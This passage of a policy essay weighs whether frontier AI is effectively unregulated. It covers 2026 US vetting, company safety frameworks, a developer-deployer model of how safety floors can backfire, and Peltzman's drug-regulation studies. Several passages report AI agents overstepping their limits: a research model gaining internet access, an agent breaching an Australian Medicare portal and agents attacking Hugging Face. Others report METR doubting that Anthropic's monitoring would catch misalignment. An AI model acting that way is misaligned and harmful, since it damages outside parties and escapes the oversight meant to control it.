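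The release of GPT-6 Astra in September suggests the opposite. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had looked at the model and asked for no changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) objects that this was not clearance, because the release did not need the government's approval. An article in Just Security likewise argues that courts would quickly stop any permit system that had no basis in statute.

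Officials vet some models, but no general rule requires developers to wait for that vetting before release. The Anthropic order came after release, and OpenAI's delay followed a request. In none of these cases did a developer release a model after officials had asked it to hold back, so companies have to guess the consequences of refusing. Anthropic's experience gives them reason to expect serious ones.

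The vetting also covers only cyberattacks, not other routes to catastrophe. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, while the tests and thresholds stayed classified. Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that it would not apply to models that anyone can download. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the developers of such models had mostly not seen the framework.

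That looks a little like the regulatory capture that 1a3orn and Cochrane predict, since large companies read the rules and small ones did not. But the small ones are exempt, and a company hoping to burden its rivals would want them covered. Secrecy is a bigger problem for safety, because a company can't direct its precautions at a threshold it doesn't know, and outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible.

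### How close this is to an unregulated market

The table sets out the main pressures on an American frontier developer apart from the frontier AI laws.

| Pressure | What it asks of the developer | What happens if the developer does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary liability | Take due care | Victims may sue after harm |
| Consumer law | Do not mislead customers | State attorneys general may sue |
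| CAISI agreements | Give access to unreleased models | Officials lose access, with no set penalty |
| June executive order | Offer access to covered models up to 30 days early | No penalty in the order, but a risk of other federal action |
| Export controls | Get a licence when ordered to | The developer breaks federal law |
| White House Accord | Hire auditors and set internal standards | No announced penalty |

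Few of these carry a penalty, which people who see AI as almost unregulated can cite as evidence. Duball describes the Accord as a self-regulatory framework, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed it. Those who say that general law already regulates AI can cite the lawsuits and what happened to Anthropic.

The lawsuits do not make AI a regulated industry for this comparison, since even an unregulated market has courts. An export-control order that takes a product away from all its users does count as regulation, because no ordinary customer, insurer or court could have done that to Anthropic in a day.

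From 2023 to 2025, American AI development was close to an unregulated market. The main federal exception was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which placed some duties on AI and cloud companies until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since June 2026, the market has no longer been close to unregulated for closed models with strong hacking abilities. Apart from new state and European duties, it is still fairly close for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model that a company uses only internally. The earlier years are therefore better evidence about an unregulated market, although the models were less dangerous then, so companies had less to be careful about.

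### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, letting outsiders report flaws, and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need in order to copy a trained model. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

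In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the sixteen companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

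A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero, and it might have good reason for secrecy. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promise than that companies broke it. The distinction makes little difference to customers and insurers, because they can't reward precautions they can't see.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. Most leading developers published a framework, though some were late. xAI issued a draft in February 2025, promised a finished version within three months and missed that deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took several weeks to publish the model's first safety documentation, which led sixty British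 parliamentarians to accuse the company of breaking its commitments.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI had dissolved the team earlier that month.

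No company paid a fine for any of this, and there is little sign that any lost customers over it. But the commitments probably achieved something, because the published frameworks gave outsiders written promises to hold companies to, and without the commitments nobody could have said that xAI or Google was late.

### Frameworks that depend on rivals

Companies both strengthened and weakened their frameworks, and some adopted stricter measures that no American law required. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used before, intended to keep people from getting the model's help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it could no longer rule that out. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added new dangers to its framework, including models that manipulate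 people and models that resist being shut down.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025 by allowing itself to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its 2023 framework had committed it to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Time magazine reported that the company had dropped this central pledge. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were moving ahead quickly. The company promised more frequent public risk reports instead.

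Companies have a reasonable argument for making their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. If a competitor has already released a model that helps people make weapons, holding back a similar one prevents less harm. But if every company makes its precautions depend on the others', the least careful developer influences the standard for all of them. A minimum safety standard that covered every developer would remove this reason for lowering precautions.

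Competition can lead companies to promise less even when no law holds them to their promises. OpenAI added its clause about rivals before any American law required a frontier developer to have a framework. Anthropic dropped its pledge soon after California's law took effect, but Kaplan attributed the decision to competition. Legal duties may still make companies more cautious about what they promise, since the law would hold them to it.

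### Safety measures in 2026

The best evidence for an unregulated market is that companies have recently delayed their own work for the sake of safety. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A delay of that length is serious for a company in a close race.

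*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the company's changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually search the containment for holes. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, and pass a review before the model moves from research to internal use and again before release. These measures address the danger that had just materialised, so the effort was well directed.

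OpenAI also rated one of its own models, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity, its highest danger level, in its *Safety overview* (2026). The rating means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and, according to The Next Web, blocked access to the most advanced hacking abilities in both versions it released. A company that cared only about sales would have had a strong reason to rate the model lower. But nobody outside OpenAI had the power to decide whether the protections were enough.

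In October Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed range of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This partly solves the problem Wang and colleagues ran into, because assessors with inside access can see precautions that the public can't.

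### Failures in 2026

According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The company deserves credit for publishing them, since a company that published nothing would look safer. But the delay in publishing matters when other people are at risk.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". A government that doesn't know about a breach can't check what else the intruder reached or warn the people affected. OpenAI had little commercial reason to report the breach quickly, since the people at risk were Australian patients and not necessarily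 its customers. A reporting duty could address this externality.

Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one who believed the company had punished them for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI said that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns. Whichever account is right, the firings may make other employees slower to raise safety problems.

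The most useful evidence about catastrophe comes from Anthropic and METR. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones with unintended goals) from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed this estimate and published its findings on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

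METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. These findings give a reason to expect the risk to rise, though they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. Capabilities are growing quickly, and a margin of safety that comes from models being weak disappears as they improve, so safeguards would have to improve at least as fast to make up for it.

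METR could write this only because Anthropic chose to show it the evidence, so the review supports voluntary openness even though it reflects badly on the safety measures it examined. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded from the summer's incidents that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient", and called for mandatory incident reporting and powers to investigate.

### Good conduct under threat of regulation

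Companies may behave well because they expect governments to pass a law if they don't. Their conduct is then partly an effect of the threat of regulation, so it would be a mistake to credit it to the free market.

This problem clearly affects some of the record. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after Anthropic lost the use of its best models. Altman publicly called the delay bad news. Tom's Hardware points out that the testing agreements of May 2026 came one day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review. The White House invited the companies to sign both the 2023 commitments and the Accord, and could have sought something stronger each time. Anthropic had already promised outside assessments when it announced METR's new access, 16 days after signing the Accord.

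OpenAI's pauses are better evidence for the market. Both came before the Accord, and the September pause followed a specific failure in the company's own systems. A developer whose model has just escaped has plenty of reasons to pause and investigate, including its reputation and the safety of its own network. But OpenAI also faced political pressure. Hiscott and colleagues report that by mid-August, members of Congress were demanding urgent action over the attack on Hugging Face.

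Concern for reputation and fear of regulation are hard to separate because the same events drive both. An article in Lawfare argues that companies have their own reasons to let CAISI test their models, since none of them wants to have skipped a federal test before a wave of cyberattacks. News that a company had done so would drive away customers and make regulation more likely.

One way to separate them is to compare what companies did when the threat of regulation was weak with what they did when it was strong. The threat was probably weakest in the first half of 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order and while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI rules. In those months OpenAI added its clause about rivals, xAI missed its deadline and Google published its safety documentation late. The pauses and embedded assessors came in the second half of 2026, when the threat was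 much stronger. This suggests that expected regulation accounts for some of the improvement.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the models also became far more dangerous between the two periods and the incidents gave companies new reasons to be careful. And Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it faced little threat of federal regulation. Such a company's behaviour is the best case for an unregulated market, but it doesn't show what less careful competitors would do if they stopped expecting a law.

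## Safety floors in the AI supply chain

In Shavell's model, a floor added to liability cannot make a firm less careful, because a single firm decides how much care to take. AI products often involve at least two firms. A company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes usually adapts a developer's general-purpose model to clinical work. It is a deployer, a company that puts a general-purpose model to a particular use. The developer and the deployer both affect how safe the software is, so a rule that binds one can change what the other does.

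*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) gives the clearest formal argument that a safety floor can backfire for this reason. It shows that a weak floor on deployers can lead the developer to cut its own safety work by more than the deployer adds. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers could then relax their own checks, knowing the restaurants had to inspect everything.

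### The two firms and their payoffs

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and the deployer builds on the result. The two firms sell the product and share the revenue. Either firm can withdraw, and then both earn nothing.

The example is easier to follow with performance left out. Let *d* be the safety that the developer supplies and *t* the final safety of the product, so that the deployer adds *t − d*. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue *v*, and the developer receives a share *s* of it. The developer's payoff is

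*s · v · t − c · d²*

and the deployer's is

*(1 − s) · v · t − k · (t − d)²*

where *c* and *k* measure how expensive safety is for each firm. Because the costs rise with the square of the effort, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Revenue rises with *t* because the model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. The units measure investment in safety, so they don't translate directly into numbers of accidents.

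### How a floor of 0.49 lowers safety

Suppose *c*, *k* and *v* are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, the deployer adds 0.25 however much the developer has supplied, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer supplies 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875 (0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs).

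Now suppose a law requires the deployer to bring the product's safety up to 0.49, slightly less than the firms were already achieving. The developer could carry on as before and earn 0.1875. But if it supplies nothing, the deployer has to supply all 0.49 itself to sell the product. The deployer does so because it would still earn 0.0049. The developer then collects half the revenue, 0.245, at no cost.

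The developer therefore supplies nothing and relies on the deployer's effort, which economists call free-riding. The deployer nearly doubles its effort, but the developer cuts its own by slightly more, so final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

By the same reasoning, the rule backfires for floors between 0.375 and 0.50. If the developer leaves the deployer to meet a floor *f*, the developer earns *f*/2 however little it supplies, so it does best to supply nothing. This earns more than 0.1875 only if *f* is above 0.375, so a lower floor changes nothing. A floor above 0.50 raises safety because the product has to reach it. Between 0.375 and 0.50, lower floors reduce safety more. A floor just above 0.375 cuts it by almost a quarter, compared with 2% for a floor of 0.49.

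The table gives the outcome under several rules, rounded where necessary.

| Rule | Developer supplies | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
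| Developer must supply 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must supply 0.5 and deployer must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor on the deployer alone can work well if it is high enough. At a floor of 1, the deployer would walk away without help, so the developer supplies just enough to keep it in business. This doubles safety but leaves the deployer with no profit. A floor on the developer alone never backfires, because the deployer still adds 0.25 to it.

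A regulator can also prevent the backfire by requiring the developer to supply the 0.25 that it would have supplied without a rule. This adds nothing to the developer's costs compared with having no rule, but stops it from cutting back when the law binds the deployer. A smaller requirement *g* on the developer narrows the harmful band to floors between 0.375 + 2*g*² and 0.50. In practice, the regulator would have to estimate what the developer would do without a rule, which is hard to observe once the rule exists.

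### How general the result is

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in an earlier version of the same paper, state the theorem with performance included. It applies when costs are quadratic, as in the example, and both firms receive some of the revenue. It also requires that each firm would invest in both safety and performance without any rule. To make this precise, let *g* and *h* now be a firm's cost coefficients for performance and safety, and let *e* measure how much work on one raises the cost of the other. Let *w* and *v* be the revenue from a unit of performance and a unit of safety. Each firm must satisfy

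*e < min( √(g · h), g · v/w, h · w/v )*

This holds whenever safety work makes performance cheaper or has no effect on its cost, and also when it makes performance only somewhat more expensive. Under these conditions, there is always some floor on the deployer alone, just below the final safety that the firms would reach without a rule, that makes the product less safe. (The 2025 version puts this floor just below the developer's own contribution. That looks like a misprint, since a floor of 0.24 in the worked example changes nothing.)

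The theorem shows that a harmful floor exists but not that one is likely. The width of the harmful band depends partly on how the firms split the revenue. If the developer in the example received a tenth of the revenue, the band would shrink to floors between 0.475 and 0.50, because the developer would gain less from free-riding.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms could choose how to split the revenue after learning about the rule but before investing. They tried three standard ways of reaching a bargain and found floors that backfired under each.

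The 2026 version keeps the model and its main results but is more cautious about them. Laufer and colleagues now say that the backfires in those simulations occurred in a narrow set of cases and had modest effects on safety, while a wider set of rules left both firms better off. They also caution that the results show what can happen and are not policy advice. This caution is right, since the numbers in the model do not come from any real company or law.

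### Why both firms might want a law

The last row of the table shows the other main result. With a floor of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the final product, safety doubles and both firms earn a third more than they would without a rule.

This is possible because each firm pays the whole cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it. Each therefore supplies only 0.25, although their combined profit would be highest if each supplied 0.5. A mutual promise to supply 0.5 would fail because the deployer moves last and earns more by breaking it. Once the developer has supplied 0.5, the deployer makes a profit of 0.3125 by supplying 0.25, but only 0.25 by supplying the promised 0.5. The developer can foresee this, so it never supplies 0.5.

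A law solves the problem by removing the deployer's option to do less. Economists call this a commitment device because it lets firms make promises they could not otherwise be trusted to keep. Both firms would be willing to pay for such a law if it cost less than they gained from it. So a company may ask for regulation to make its business partners do their part, and not only to keep out competitors, which is the motive Cochrane suspects.

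This result is also fairly general. Laufer and colleagues prove that floors slightly above the safety level the firms would choose anyway can benefit both firms under nearly the same conditions as the backfire. The exception is when safety and performance strongly reinforce each other. The market may then already give both firms enough reason to invest, and a stricter rule could still raise safety but might not raise their profits.

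### A model in which weak floors do no harm

Tsoy reaches a different conclusion about weak floors, using the model of competing travel agencies and their chatbot supplier. The supplier (the developer) first invests in safety, then bargains with each agency (a deployer) over the fee for using its chatbot. The agencies then add their own safety measures and compete for customers.

Each deployer in this model has a target for total safety, which depends on how much accidents cost it in lost reputation or penalties and on how expensive safety is. It tops up whatever the developer has supplied. If *T* is the target and *D* is what the developer's work is worth to the deployer, the deployer adds

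*max(0, T − D)*

Final safety is therefore *T* or *D*, whichever is larger. A floor at or below *T* changes nothing. With a higher floor, neither the developer nor the deployers invest less than before, and final safety rises if it was below the floor. If the floor is very strict, the deployers may stop using the model. That would prevent accidents with the chatbot, but customers would lose its benefits.

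A floor on the developer never lowers total safety in Tsoy's model either. But unless it pushes the developer's contribution above *T*, it only moves work from the deployers to the developer. This can still be worthwhile, because the developer's work serves every deployer at once. Tsoy finds that a moderate floor on the developer raises the industry's combined profits as long as the deployers still invest something.

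### Which assumptions make the difference

Tsoy attributes the backfire to Laufer and colleagues using simplified costs and leaving out competition and detailed bargaining. The formulas give a more exact explanation. In the worked example, without a floor, the deployer adds 0.25 however little the developer supplies, so a developer that cuts back makes the product less safe and loses revenue. A floor removes that penalty by forcing the deployer to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, deployers make up the difference even without a law, so a floor below their target gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back. A single deployer would do the same, so competition between deployers affects how high the target is but isn't needed to prevent the backfire.

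The outcome also depends on when the firms bargain. In the worked example, they settle the developer's share before it invests, so the deployer isn't compensated for the extra work. In Tsoy's model, they agree on a fee after the developer invests, so a developer that leaves more work to deployers can't charge them as much.

Changing this one assumption removes the backfire from the worked example. Suppose the firms wait until the developer has invested, then agree on a fixed fee that gives each firm half the revenue left after the deployer's costs. The deployer keeps all the revenue from any extra safety, so it adds 0.5, while the developer still supplies 0.25. Final safety is 0.75, and no floor below that level changes what either firm does.

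Real contracts probably fall between these cases. Many deployers pay a published price and can test a model before they choose it. If one developer supplied no safety under a floor of 0.49, a deployer could raise its profit from 0.0049 to 0.1875 by switching to a rival that supplied 0.25 on the same terms. Laufer and colleagues leave competition among developers and among deployers to future work. A floor seems most likely to backfire as it does in their model when a deployer depends on one developer and agrees to the terms before knowing how safe the model will be.

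The models also differ on how much it matters whom the law targets. In an appendix, Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability for accidents from the deployers to the developer leaves investment and profits unchanged, because the developer passes the cost on through higher fees. Making the developer liable for costs that nobody paid before usually raises investment. But it can lower investment if the developer can do little to avoid those costs, because they then mostly reduce the profits that pay for safety work.

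### Harms that nobody in the market pays for

Both models assume that safety is good for business. Customers pay for it in the worked example, and accidents cost the deployers money in Tsoy's model. Neither model gives firms a reason to care about harm to outsiders when that harm costs the firms nothing. Tsoy adds uncompensated harm to consumers in an appendix, but only to calculate how much safety would be best for society, so it doesn't affect what the firms do.

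A weak floor can do less harm when customers pay less for safety, which limits the backfire argument. In the worked example, a floor reduces safety if it is set between 3/8 and 1/2 of *v*, the amount customers pay for a unit of safety. If they paid a tenth as much, safety without a rule would be only 0.05, and a weak floor could reduce it by at most 0.0125. If they paid nothing, the firms would supply no safety without a rule, so no rule could lower it.

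The argument is therefore weakest for the dangers that give governments the best reason to regulate. Few customers will pay much extra for a chatbot that refuses to help other people build biological weapons. A developer might still take precautions to protect its reputation, and might cut them if a law made deployers responsible. But the model does not include that motive, so this claim would need separate evidence.

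Some precautions against catastrophe also can't pass from one firm to the other. A clinical software company can't stop thieves from copying the developer's model or contain it during training. The economic models also don't cover a developer's internal use of its own systems, such as OpenAI's use of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because no deployer is involved. Other economists have modelled races between developers, which are closer to the usual concern about catastrophe.

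Both models assume that firms obey the law or face penalties large enough to make them. Weaker enforcement could make the backfire either more or less severe. Suppose the developer in the worked example supplies nothing because it expects the deployer to meet the floor of 0.49, but the deployer ignores the law and adds its usual 0.25. The product is then half as safe as it would have been without a rule. But a developer that expected deployers to ignore the law would have no reason to cut back.

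Laufer and colleagues also assume that the deployer can't make the product less safe than the model it received. They acknowledge in a footnote that, in practice, adapting a model for better performance can weaken its safeguards. That risk is a reason to have some rule for deployers, even if the developer has been careful.

### Rules that bind only deployers

Policymakers often choose whom to regulate by looking for the company that can most easily prevent the harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, advises them to identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it as precisely as they can. Laufer replies in Fast Company Middle East that looking for a single actor misses the point, because a rule for one company changes what the others do. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*,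 likewise recommend constraints across the wider AI ecosystem.

The European Union came close to adopting the kind of rule that Laufer warns about. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act originally covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, and lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Act now puts duties on both model developers and the companies that build applications, but the developer's duties mostly concern documentation and copyright unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. A high-risk application built on a model without that classification could still be subject to a safety floor that binds only the company building the application.

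The new frontier AI laws in California and New York put their duties on developers, so this backfire does not apply to them. Deployer-only rules are more common in ordinary professional law. For example, a court can penalise a lawyer for filing a document that cites invented cases, whichever chatbot produced them. New York City's hiring law also regulates the user, forbidding employers to use automated hiring tools that lack a recent bias audit. But it sets no minimum score, so it works more like a disclosure rule than a safety floor.

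A rule that applies only to deployers would still often reach the largest developers, because they sell their own chatbots directly to the public. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so it can't save money by leaving the safety work to another company. Free-riding is therefore likely to be greatest for models that a developer sells mainly to other businesses. Researchers could look for it by checking whether developers of these models spend less on preventing medical or legal errors after a new rule makes their business customers responsible for those errors.

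## Drug approval and car safety standards

In the 1970s the American economist Sam Peltzman made the two best-known claims that safety rules fail. He argued that stricter approval of new drugs in the United States did patients more harm than good, because some medicines arrived late or never. He also argued that federal safety standards for cars had not reduced road deaths, because people drove the safer cars less carefully. Critics of regulation still cite both claims, but neither study found that the rules led drug companies or car makers to take worse precautions.

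### The drug market before approval

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing whether the mixture was toxic. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The law did not require safety tests, and officials could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

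Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which introduced a mild form of pre-release approval. A manufacturer had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could sell the drug.

Ordinary market pressure is weak for prescription drugs. Seidman (1977) explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that doctors choose the drugs their patients take, and they rely heavily on what the manufacturer tells them. They also learn little from their own cases, because only a large controlled trial can separate a drug's effect from chance. In the less regulated markets of Latin America, manufacturers generally made bigger claims for their drugs and gave less information about the hazards than they did in the United States.

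The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA never let it onto the American market because the agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence for the drug's safety inadequate. While she waited, doctors in Germany and Australia discovered that it caused the deformities. An article in Regulation (2024), the Cato Institute's magazine, argues that FDA reviewers had no reason to suspect this danger from their data. That may be true, but it doesn't count against requiring approval, because Kelsey could block the drug without suspecting this particular danger.

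Thalidomide still harmed people in the United States, because the 1938 law barely regulated drugs that companies were still testing. According to Seidman, the manufacturer sent more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. American women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had ten babies with deformities.

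Congress tightened the law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using controlled studies instead of the testimonials that had often been enough before. They also had to submit a testing plan before trying the drug on people, and get those people's consent. The FDA could stop a trial, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency hadn't objected.

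### Peltzman's study of new drugs

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients gained from the 1962 law. He counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active substance nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted this equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

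*n = a + b · X + c · P − k · N*

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* and *P* measure recent prescriptions and recent spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of new drugs that companies had already introduced. The data determine the constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *k*. In this model, companies develop more drugs when the market grows and fewer when they have already introduced many. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall from that prediction to the law.

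Losing those drugs might have helped patients if the drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, purchases of new drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them. But the drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 held an average of 8.3% of their markets one year after launch and the same share three years later.

Hospitals, whose drug committees might be harder to fool, bought relatively few of the new drugs at first, but by the fourth year they were buying them almost as heavily as everyone else. Peltzman took this to mean that the hospitals had been too cautious.

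He then put yearly dollar values on the law's effects, at 1970 levels of drug sales.

| Effect of the 1962 law | Peltzman's estimate per year |
| --- | --- |
| Benefits lost because companies introduced fewer drugs | $300–400 million |
| Higher prices because of weaker competition | about $50 million |
| Money saved on ineffective drugs, judging by doctors' purchases | close to zero |
| Money saved on ineffective drugs, judging by expert reviews | $56–139 million |

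Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on all the drugs they bought.

### Objections to the drug study

The most common objection is that other things changed around 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that Peltzman's equation covers demand for drugs but not what made them harder to develop. Researchers may have already made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have frightened companies and doctors away from new drugs regardless of the law. Advances in toxicology may have led companies to run more and costlier tests in their own interest.

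Testing seems to have been expanding before the new law. Seidman cites the reports that one company, Parke-Davis, sent to the FDA. They grew from 27 pages in 1938 to 430 in 1958 and 12,370 in 1962, too early for the law to have had much effect. By 1968 a report ran to about 72,000 pages. The reports covered different kinds of drugs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

However, a comparison with Britain supports Peltzman. British companies had the same science and had also seen the thalidomide disaster, but they faced lighter rules. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, and in 1966–71 only 0.52 times as many. The American rate fell by more than half relative to the British one, which makes it hard to believe that the 1962 law had only a small effect.

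Peltzman's claim that the law screened out few useless drugs is weaker. It assumes that doctors can tell within four years whether a drug works, which Seidman doubts. He found that drugs experts rated poorly lost about 13% of their market share each year, so doctors learned something. But the American Medical Association figures he used suggest that new drugs improved. The association's experts raised doubts about the effectiveness or value of 16 of the 80 new drugs they assessed from 1960 to 1962, and only 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970.

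The 1962 law required the FDA to re-examine older drugs, and by 1984 this much larger review had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of these were combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman largely left out of his calculations, so the review doesn't refute his figures for new substances. It does show that a market that required safety approval but not proof of effectiveness had left many ineffective products on sale.

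As Peltzman himself stated, his 1973 article does not cover the law's specific effects on drug safety. This is its biggest limitation for the question of safety. He tried to estimate those effects separately by weighing an occasional disaster like thalidomide against the harm from delaying major advances. Seidman calls this analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law would prevent or which advances it would delay.

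Peltzman's comparison, like most that critics use, is also between a strict approval law and a milder one. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the FDA does more harm than good, based on comparisons with the years before 1962, with other countries, and with off-label prescribing, where doctors prescribe a drug for a use the FDA has not approved. Off-label prescribing is the closest of these to a free market. But a drug prescribed off-label has already passed a safety review for another use, so even this comparison tests the rules on effectiveness much better than the rules on safety.

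The 1962 law almost certainly improved safety measures by making companies replace testimonials with controlled trials and closing the gap that let thalidomide reach 20,000 Americans. It is unclear how much of the improvement would have happened without the law. If better science and fear of another thalidomide explain part of the decline in new drugs, they probably also explain part of the improvement in testing.

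### The two errors a regulator can make

A regulator can err by approving a drug that turns out to be harmful or by keeping a good drug from patients who need it. Strict approval makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, a retrospective on Peltzman's work, points out that many patients die during the years a drug awaits approval, including some who would gladly have accepted its risks.

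Officials get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one because the victims are easier to find. Someone who has a heart attack after taking a new drug can sue, talk to reporters and testify to Congress. The family of someone who died before a drug came out usually can't know whether it would have worked. The Center for Progressive Reform describes a long-standing complaint that such incentives made FDA reviewers overprotective. In the 1980s, AIDS campaigners joined the calls for faster approval.

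A simple formula shows how the errors trade off. Let *m* be the probability that a drug is harmful, *H* the number of people a harmful drug would kill before anyone withdrew it, *B* the number of lives a good drug would save each year, and *T* the years that extra testing takes. If the tests catch every harmful drug, they save lives overall when

*m · H > (1 − m) · B · T*

Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it is good and kill 20,000 people if it is harmful, and extra tests would take a year. If there is a 10% chance that the drug is harmful, the tests would prevent 2,000 deaths in expectation, while the delay would cause 900. If the chance is 2%, the tests would prevent only 400 deaths and the delay would cause 980. A reviewer who is blamed for deaths from harmful drugs but not for deaths from delay will order the tests in both cases.

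A safety rule that delays one product can also backfire by pushing people towards another that nobody has checked. The economist Casey Mulligan estimated that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. Part of the cost came from people turning to potentially harmful remedies that the FDA does not regulate.

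### Review deadlines

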